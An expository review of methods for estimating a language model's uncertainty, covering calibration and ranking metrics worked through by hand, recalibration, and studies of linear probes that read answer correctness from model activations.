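# Reading a Language Model's Uncertainty from Its Activations or from Disagreement Between Models

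## What it means for a language model to be uncertain, and how an estimate is judged

Uncertainty estimation tries to give each of a language model's answers a number that indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong. This is needed because large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, write false answers as fluently as true ones. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who asks whether two medications interact and gets a confident wrong answer, with nothing in the output to show that it is wrong. With a usable estimate, the system around the model could withhold the answer, look up the fact, or pass the question to a person.

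### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns every token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at each position: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each position by itself. The vectors at each layer and token are the model's activations. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. An answer y of T tokens to a question x therefore has the probability

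p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of estimation methods, that each step from activations to text discards information. The final conversion to probabilities drops the length of the activation vector, and grouping answers by meaning drops their wording. An observer with the activations can compute anything that an observer with only the output probabilities can, but the reverse does not hold. In one of their examples, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gives the same wrong answer to a maths question in every sample, so its outputs look certain, yet its activations lie near a direction that the researchers associate with uncertainty. A single chosen example is weak evidence, and how often activations reveal an error that the outputs do not is an empirical question.

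### Why a probable answer need not be a true one

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to match the frequencies of text. The probability it computes is therefore an obvious but flawed estimate of its uncertainty, because a high probability means "typical, not correct", in the words of *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). For example, *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the usual colour.

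A model can also seem uncertain because it divides probability among different wordings of the same answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but each can have a low probability even when the model is confident of the answer. Adding up the probabilities of strings that share a meaning removes this problem. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) does this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, models that had been through only the first stage of training were well calibrated when they answered immediately, so they were right on about 70% of the questions where their confidence was 70%. Many of the models trained further to follow instructions, which are the versions people use,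 were overconfident. Letting a model reason step by step before answering also made calibration worse on maths problems.

The probability that even a perfect model should give an outcome depends on the model's purpose, which Wagner and Abend illustrate with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model meant to report the odds should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, but a model trained to predict the outcome as accurately as possible should give it 1.0, because always guessing the likelier side is right most often.

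### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation. A model that spreads its probability over several countries has epistemic uncertainty, meaning that it lacks a fact that more data or a larger model could supply. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations ("a", "the", "located"), and even a model with unlimited training data would spread its probability over them. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it comes from the prompt rather than from a gap in the model. Entropy, the usual measure of spread (−Σ p log p over the possible tokens), can be high in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

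The textbook way to separate them imagines many versions of the model, each with weights θ that fit the training data about equally well:

H[y | x] = E_θ H[y | x, θ] + I[y; θ | x].

The left side is the entropy of the versions' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy within each version, which represents the aleatoric part. The second is the mutual information between prediction and weights, which represents the epistemic part. It is large when each version is confident of a different country, and zero when all versions make the same prediction. A deployed language model, however, is a single set of weights. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, the second term is then zero by construction, and the formula counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues worked around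 this by using a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They labelled a small model's uncertainty epistemic where the larger model was confident. Some of those labels are wrong because the larger model also lacks some knowledge.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the class of models and the inputs one allows. For example, two categories that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that the dichotomy does not help developers of interactive systems. The distinction still has some practical use, because a system should respond to an ambiguous request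 with a clarifying question and to a missing fact with a search or a referral. For factual questions with one right answer, which supply most of the evidence on this subject, nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic, so an estimate can be judged more simply, by whether it predicts error.

### Where an estimate can come from

Researchers can estimate a language model's uncertainty by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the frozen model's activations to predict whether its answer is right. They can also ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer. A third method measures disagreement, either among several answers from one model or among several models. The last method uses a probability distribution over weights, usually those of the final layer or a small add-on, to produce a range of predictions for a single question.

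### Ranking and calibration, by hand

Uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so researchers compare an estimate with something that does, normally whether the answer is correct. In a hypothetical example, a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three methods each assign a confidence score to every answer. The first method's scores are spread across the scale, the second's are clustered near the top, and the third's are all the same.

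| Answer | Outcome | Spread | Crowded | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| B | right | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| C | right | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| D | wrong | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| E | right | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| F | right | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| G | wrong | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| H | wrong | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| I | right | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| J | wrong | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

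AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score, or equally a lower confidence score, than a random right one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The spread score ranks three right answers as more certain than D, five as more certain than G, five as more certain than H, and all six as more certain than J. It therefore orders 19 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.79. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

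Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's size:

ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

With bins 0.2 wide, A to E fall in the top bin under the spread score, with mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80. F, G and H have mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.33. For I and J, both figures are 0.50. Weighting each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by the bin's share of the total gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.16.

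The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The spread score has a Brier score of 0.215. *VOLTA* (2026) gives the standard decomposition of the Brier score as the inherent difficulty of the data, minus the confidence score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, plus its calibration error.

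| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.215 |
| Crowded | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.361 |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.240 |

The crowded score ranks the answers perfectly, giving every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. But it is very inaccurate as a probability, because it assigns 95% confidence to answers that are always wrong. The flat score gives every answer the overall accuracy, so its calibration error is zero, but it is useless for finding mistakes. Liang and colleagues make the same point about constant scores, which is a reason to distrust any paper that reports only calibration error. Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Bins narrow enough to separate 0.99 from 0.95 would raise the crowded score's error from 0.374 to 0.386, and the change can be larger on real data.

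A risk-coverage curve is closer to how people use a score. It ranks the answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the answers given (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). With the spread score, a system that answers only when the score is above 0.89 covers 30% of the questions with no errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raises coverage to 50% and risk to 20%, and answering everything raises the risk to 40%. The crowded score allows 60% coverage with no errors, but only if the operator knows to set the threshold between 0.95 and 0.99. If the operator treats the scores as probabilities of being correct and sets the threshold at 0.90, the system answers every question and gets 40% of them wrong.

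### What recalibration repairs

That operator's problem has a cheap remedy. Someone collects answers with known outcomes, keeps them apart from the test questions, and uses them to learn a new label for each score. For the crowded score, 0.99 becomes roughly 1 and 0.95 roughly 0, and calibration error all but vanishes. A common recipe, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b in

new score = σ(a × logit(old score) + b),

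where logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)) and σ is its inverse. The labelled answers have to be separate because a map can fit the accidents of the answers that produced it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes one way to economise on them: split the data into ten parts, fit on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate.

The spread score gains less from relabelling. Its five highest values can be changed to about 0.8 and its five lowest to about 0.4, the true frequencies of right answers in the two groups. But D still scores higher than E, F and I, and the AUROC is still 19/24. No strictly increasing relabelling can change the AUROC, because it depends only on order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves the same for the risk-coverage curve, because any threshold on the new scores keeps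 exactly the same answers as some threshold on the old scores.

In real data, too, recalibration can reduce calibration error without making a score much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues scored 1,953 responses from seven models by the models' stated confidence. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.299 to 0.034 and left the AUROC at 0.610. Shen's extreme case is Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on grade-school science questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516, so the recalibrated score reflected the model's low accuracy but was almost useless for picking out the right answers. Isotonic regression, which relabels scores with a step function, can change the AUROC slightly because it merges neighbouring scores into ties. In the data of Hayes and colleagues, it raised the AUROC to 0.644. The merging also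 leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's experiments, it reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about five.

Good ranking is therefore harder to get than good calibration. Hayes and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge answers and tested it on four models it had not seen in training. Platt scaling with 100 labelled answers per model reduced the judge's calibration error from 0.21–0.30 to about 0.08 or less. No comparable fix exists for a score that ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

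An AUROC is only as reliable as the verdicts on which answers are right. For free-text answers, those verdicts usually come from a word-overlap formula or another language model. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a random fraction p of the verdicts is flipped, the measured value becomes AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. With one verdict in ten flipped, the 0.79 above would fall to 0.73. Random errors affect all methods alike, but systematic errors can favour one of them. By choosing a favourable correctness formula, Ielanskyi and colleagues raised the share of benchmarks on which one simple method ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 50%. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) traces one such distortion to answer length, which can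 affect both the uncertainty score and the verdict. Small gaps between methods in different papers therefore deserve little weight.

### Two questions for the evidence

Evaluating each way of estimating uncertainty means testing whether its score identifies errors, and whether it still does so when the questions, the models or the incentives change.

An estimate that does well on familiar data may do worse when conditions change. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under changed conditions. Shen's measurements support this, since the best single correction factor for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. Ranking also gets worse. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on textbook-style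 medical questions lost an average of 0.095 AUROC when the questions were written in other styles.

The incentives in a model's training can affect its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B on the same questions. The original model and a version trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained to produce the answers that raters prefer, was significantly miscalibrated.

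## Evidence that activations carry a signal of correctness

Preference training can distort the probabilities a model gives its answers, but those probabilities are only the last step of the model's computation. A correctness probe uses activations from earlier steps to predict whether an answer is right, while the model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed. Many experiments show that these probes predict correctness better than chance. It is harder to establish what they detect. Models get more hard questions wrong, so a probe could score well by recognising hard questions without detecting anything about the model's own state.

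### Building a probe

Researchers start with questions whose answers a program can check. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset to develop its probes and kept another 5,000 for the final test. The model usually answers each question several times, because it picks tokens partly at random and may succeed on one try and fail on the next.

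A program compares the answers with the reference solution and assigns labels. The label can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the share of right answers among several samples. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used a majority-vote label, which is 1 if the most common of five answers is right. These labels measure different things, so a probe that predicts the vote well may predict single answers less well.

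Next, the researchers run the model on the question and save one activation vector, h, from a chosen layer and token. They often choose a token at the end of the prompt, because attention can gather information from the whole question by that point. In chat models, the prompt ends with a short fixed string of markers that closes the user's turn and opens the model's. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried the tokens in that string at every layer.

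The probe itself is usually a logistic regression, which Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, write in the standard form

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. If h had only two numbers, (2, −1), with w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the weighted sum plus b would be 0.8 and p would be 0.69. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction the activation lies. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the activations must contain the information in a form that needs little further computation to extract.

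Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the label and N the number of training examples. The first part grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part, called regularisation, penalises large weights. It matters because an activation can have 4,000 entries or more while the training set has only a few thousand questions, and without a penalty the probe could fit accidents of the training data.

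The researchers choose the layer, the token and λ by performance on a separate validation set, then run the best probe on the test questions. Because this probe is picked as the best of many, its validation score tends to be too high. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the AUROC of Lugoloobi and colleagues' best probe on MATH fell from 0.891 in validation to 0.846 on the test. On AIME, a harder competition with only 30 test questions, it fell from 0.867 to 0.679.

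All answers to the same question must also stay on the same side of the train-test split. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that the results of an earlier paper by the same author were inflated, partly because examples built from the same source item appeared in both the training and test data.

### Before, during or after the answer

A probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt gives one score per question. It takes little compute because the model does not have to generate any text, but it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A probe at the last token of a finished answer can make this distinction because the activation there also depends on the answer. Probes at the tokens in between can track the model's reasoning as it develops.

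Researchers can easily misjudge which of these an experiment has measured. Kirin initially cut each text just before the line where the model was supposed to give its final answer, and described the result as a prediction made before the answer. In a later check of 1,557 answers to logic questions, 56% already contained the correct conclusion above that line, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer.

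A model's choice can also be present in its activations before any text reveals it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt gave multiple-choice questions to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. A probe could identify the position of the winning option right after the last option was presented, before the prompt asked for an answer. The letter the model would output became readable only close to the point where the model had to write it. The paper sometimes describes its labels as the correct option and sometimes as the one the model will select, so this is better evidence about when a choice forms than about whether the activations reveal mistakes.

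### Early work

The method of sampling answers, labelling them and training a model to predict the labels goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A question with 20 right and 10 wrong answers entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model for the probability that it knows the answer, and trained it on these labels. A model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. But the training changed the whole model along with the new output, so the experiment does not show that a probe could have found the signal in the original activations.

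Kadavath and colleagues tested whether their classifier was learning only how hard a question is in general. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's score averaged 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's score averaged 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model's score therefore contained something specific to that model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

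In a second check, the researchers trained two classifiers to predict B's successes, one starting from B and the other from A. The one starting from B did better, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. For predicting A's successes, the starting model made no difference (0.863 both times). Most of what these classifiers learned about trivia apparently applied to both models.

The score responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for an obscure question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles. This rise shows that the classifier had not merely memorised which topics are obscure.

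Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on the activations of two models without changing the models' weights. They built 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling in a sentence from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and making false versions with values from other rows. They recorded each model's activations at five layers as it processed the statements, and trained a small non-linear network to classify the statements as true or false from those activations. They always tested the classifier on a topic left out of its training data. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

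For one of the two models, Meta's OPT-6.7B, the classifier was most accurate on the 20th of 32 layers, at 71%, and reached 64% on the last layer. The same classifier reached only 54% when trained on the outputs of BERT, an older language model. OPT also reached only 54% when it judged the statements itself after being shown a few labelled examples. The results varied by topic, from 81% on cities to 61% on animals. Most of this evidence concerns statements that the researchers wrote, which differ somewhat from a model's own mistakes, though Azaria and Mitchell also report good results on a set of generated sentences.

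Orgad and colleagues then compared probes across tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe carried over to tasks of a similar type but failed on different ones, and that Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Lugoloobi and colleagues addressed the problem of difficulty with better data. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Each problem had a difficulty score calculated from the students' results, much as a chess rating is calculated from game results. They could therefore train one probe to predict how hard a problem is for people and another to predict how often the model solves it, using activations from the same prompts.

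They compared the probes with two baselines that use only the text of the question. The first uses the question's length in words. The second, TF-IDF, fits a linear model to the question's word counts, with rarer words given more weight. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted and true orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

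| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

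The probes beat the baselines on both targets, but they predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's own success. Some of that gap may come from the labels. GPT-OSS-20B's success rates were estimated from five samples per question, compared with 50 for the Qwen models, and at high effort the model solves most of the problems, which leaves less variation to predict. The training set for these probes was also small, at 640 problems.

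The two signals are still distinct. At every effort setting, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B's own success predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. The correlation between that probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort, while the length of the model's reasoning followed human difficulty more closely as effort rose. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of reasoning is a poor predictor of failure.

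When the target was whether an answer was right or wrong, Lugoloobi and colleagues reported AUROC averaged over the MATH, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and AIME test sets. For single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe reached 0.84, against 0.64 for word counts and 0.61 for question length. These averages are noisy because they give the 30 AIME questions as much weight as the 5,000 from MATH. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe scored 0.68 on single answers, below question length at 0.73, but 0.85 on majority votes. Results on MATH alone are more stable. There, for the majority votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe reached 0.845, word counts 0.761 and question length 0.68. The probe was clearly better, but much of its performance can be matched using only the wording of the question.

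Activations also carry a signal of correctness in programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. The best probe, for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, had an AUROC of 0.91, but word counts alone reached up to 0.86. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.71.

### What happens when the model reasons for longer

In the study's best-known result, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% as its effort setting went from low to high, while the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, still reached 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that with longer reasoning, the signal is still in the activations before the answer, but in a form that a linear probe can no longer read. The results on the separate test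 sets are less clear-cut.

| Test set | Test questions | Linear, low | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Non-linear, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

The accuracy figures of 86.6% and 92.0% are for MATH, where the linear probe did not get worse. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At high effort the model got only two of the 30 AIME questions wrong, so changing where one wrong answer ranks can move the AUROC by as much as 0.5. The recovery with the non-linear probe also comes entirely from AIME, because that probe did worse than the linear one on MATH and GSM8K.

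The AMC problems, which the average leaves out, are better evidence of a change. With extra reasoning, the model's accuracy on these problems rose from 60.3% to 83.7%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell by 0.10. The non-linear probe did not recover any of that loss. But the word-count baseline's AUROC also fell, from 0.692 to 0.625, which suggests a simpler explanation for much of the decline. Extra reasoning probably fixes many of the mistakes that were predictable from the question, and the remaining mistakes are harder to predict with any method that uses only the question.

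### Sending questions to cheaper models

Even a moderately good prediction can save money if it comes before the expensive part of the work. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. For each question, their router picks the option i with the highest value of

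pᵢ − λcᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, cᵢ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the operator cares about cost.

GPT-OSS-20B at high effort answered 92.0% of the MATH questions correctly, for $40.00 at a commercial host's prices. The router reached 92.1% for $12.56, which is the basis for the paper's claim of savings of up to 70%. However, GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort reached 91.4% for $11.78 without any router. The router improved only slightly on that, reaching 91.7% for $10.35 at one setting. A router with perfect knowledge of which option would succeed would have reached 95.7% for $6.37, so better predictions could still improve the results a good deal.

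On AIME, the router matched the strongest option's 93.3% accuracy at 37% lower cost, though the test again had only 30 questions. On GSM8K, it had essentially no advantage over always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was as accurate as any option and among the cheapest.

### A test on single tokens

Questions with one right answer cover little of what language models write. In ordinary text, much of a model's uncertainty is aleatoric. Ahdritz and colleagues used their larger-model labels to test whether a small model's activations distinguish aleatoric uncertainty from missing knowledge. Their probe uses those activations to predict whether the large model would be confident at a token where the small model is unsure.

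The researchers put much of their work into making the test hard to pass for the wrong reasons. They used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the large model could not be confident just because it had memorised the passage. They also had to account for the two models' tendency to be unsure at the same tokens. This meant a probe could do well by reporting the small model's own entropy, which anyone can calculate from its output without a probe.

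To prevent this, the researchers sorted tokens into narrow bands by the small model's entropy and trained a separate probe for each band. In the main experiments they kept only tokens where that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to an even spread over four to eight tokens. Within such a band, the small model's entropy is a poor predictor of the large model's. With Meta's LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B as the large one, the best possible threshold on the small model's entropy gave an AUROC of only 0.54.

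They then left an artificial gap between the two classes by discarding tokens that fell between them. A token counted as "confident" if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and as "unsure" if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's entropy. They also balanced the classes, overall and for each preceding token. Models are nearly always unsure after a full stop, for instance, so without this balancing a probe could have learned to recognise full stops.

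A linear probe on the middle layer of LLaMA 7B predicted the confidence of LLaMA 30B with an AUROC of 0.94, and that of LLaMA 65B with 0.93. A stronger baseline, the entropy of the small model after its last layer was retrained to imitate the large model, reached 0.63 and 0.66. With two smaller models from the Pythia family, the probe's AUROC was 0.87. The probes trained on Wikipedia also scored 0.82 and 0.79 for the LLaMA pairs and 0.67 for Pythia when tested on computer code without further training.

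The gap inflates these numbers, and nobody could apply it in practice, because knowing which tokens to discard requires running the large model. With a single boundary instead of a gap, the AUROC for the LLaMA 7B and 65B pair was between 0.80 and 0.85, still far above the 0.54 to 0.58 from an entropy threshold. This test still used balanced data. In ordinary text, where tokens of the "confident" class are rare, Ahdritz and colleagues say that their method is usually right about the tokens it flags but misses many others.

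They also found a weaker signal of the distinction without training a probe. They put a copy of the prompt, completed with one of the small model's guesses, in front of the original prompt and measured how readily the model repeated the guess. They expected a model to repeat a suggestion more readily when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are acceptable. The AUROC was 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 30B but close to chance for Pythia.

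The experiment is strong evidence that a small model's activations contain information about its uncertainty that is missing from its entropy. But the labels record the confidence of a larger model, which can be confident and wrong. A probe of this type can therefore suggest where a better model would know more, but it can't establish that an answer is correct.

### Early in the reasoning

Kirin's experiments test whether the activations also reflect how a particular attempt is going, which a probe that reads only the question cannot show. They use Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, so a probe can read each layer at four stages. The questions are synthetic logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

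After correcting the mistake with the final-answer line, Kirin read the activations over only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded attempts that had already stated an answer. A linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. The probabilities of the tokens written so far gave an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. The test covered 412 answers, 45 of them wrong.

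Much of this signal reflected how difficult the questions were. Prompt length and the number of logical steps required were enough to predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the activations alone reached 0.683, and a baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the question reached 0.681. Using both together gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

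Kirin then compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, to rule out the effect of difficulty. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%). This is the most direct evidence here that activations can carry information about a particular attempt. A simple word-count classifier that read the same 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%, so the result does not show that this information is found only in activations. Both methods seem to have detected attempts that were rushing towards a wrong answer. In a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt went on to state its answer first, and only 52% of the time otherwise.

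The finding has not yet been replicated on another dataset or model. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on a sister model of Ouro-RLTT, but both intervals included chance. Reading answer quality from activations does not require the looping design, since Kirin also succeeded in training probes to rank finished answers on a standard model.

### A direction from fifty examples

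Probes normally need thousands of labelled answers, but Armstrong and colleagues needed only fifty questions with multiple-choice options. They fed each question to a frozen model with one option at a time and recorded the activation at the last token, scaled to length 1. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the right one. The average of these fifty differences is the direction d, and the score of any new answer A to a question Q is

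score = d · h(Q, A).

The only fitting is taking averages and choosing a layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. A logistic regression trained on the same examples chose the right option at a rate within 2.1 percentage points of this method's, and using 100 questions instead of 50 did not help.

Subtracting the wrong answers is essential. When the subtracted activations came from the same question with no answer instead, the resulting direction mostly captured whether any answer was present. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the right option 35% of the time with that direction, 61% with the direction that subtracts wrong answers, and 41% when choosing the option with the highest probability.

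The fifty-example direction detected errors with an AUROC of 0.693 on 1,999 question-answer pairs, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability. This is an improvement, but the scores of right and wrong answers still overlap heavily. The researchers also supplied all of these answers from the multiple-choice options, so the test did not include mistakes the model had made itself.

The method failed when Armstrong and colleagues applied it to answers that a model wrote freely. The model produced five candidate answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions, and they used the direction to choose among them. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the candidates. They attribute the failure to a difference in format. The direction came from short answers such as "Photosynthesis", but the model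 often answered in whole sentences, whose last token has a quite different activation. They suggest fitting the direction on answers in the same format as those it will score, but have not tested whether this works.

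## What a correctness probe reads, and where it fails

There is strong evidence that a probe can read a signal of correctness from a model's activations. There is patchier evidence that this signal is more than a property of the question's text, that it survives a change of domain, and that the model's own computation uses it. When a probe succeeds, researchers often say that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong, which combines all four claims.

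### Reading the signal on familiar kinds of question

The broadest evidence that simple probes can read correctness comes from *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Earlier papers often changed the probe's input, the training data and the prompts together, which made it hard to tell which change caused an improvement. Srey and colleagues changed one at a time. They had each of five open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, answer about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA ask for short factual answers, BoolQ and StrategyQA ask for a yes or no, and CommonsenseQA and ARC are multiple choice. For each model and dataset, they trained probes on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest.

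They compared 19 kinds of input. Some were plain activations, taken from the last token or averaged over tokens and layers. Others were output probabilities or attention weights, which set how much each position draws on each earlier token. The rest were summary measures from earlier papers, such as how much the activation changes from layer to layer, and combinations of these.

The six best inputs, with average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.83, were all activations or attention weights with little processing, in one case combined with an output probability. A more elaborate measure, of how far an answer's activations lie from those of correct answers, reached only 0.65. On Qwen-3-8B, non-linear probes improved results for weak inputs but made little difference for strong ones. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe, and more labels brought only modest gains. The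 probes' probabilities were less reliable than their rankings. The probe trained on the input with the best AUROC had a calibration error of 0.23, so an operator would still have to recalibrate it.

The prompt also affects how well a probe works. Srey and colleagues told two of the models to give only the answer, to write one sentence of reasoning first, or to reason at length. On multiple-choice questions, probes were generally worst when the models wrote a single sentence of reasoning, although the answers were no less accurate. The probes partly recovered when the models reasoned at length. On a set of competition maths problems, however, reasoning improved both Gemma-3-12B's accuracy and its probes.

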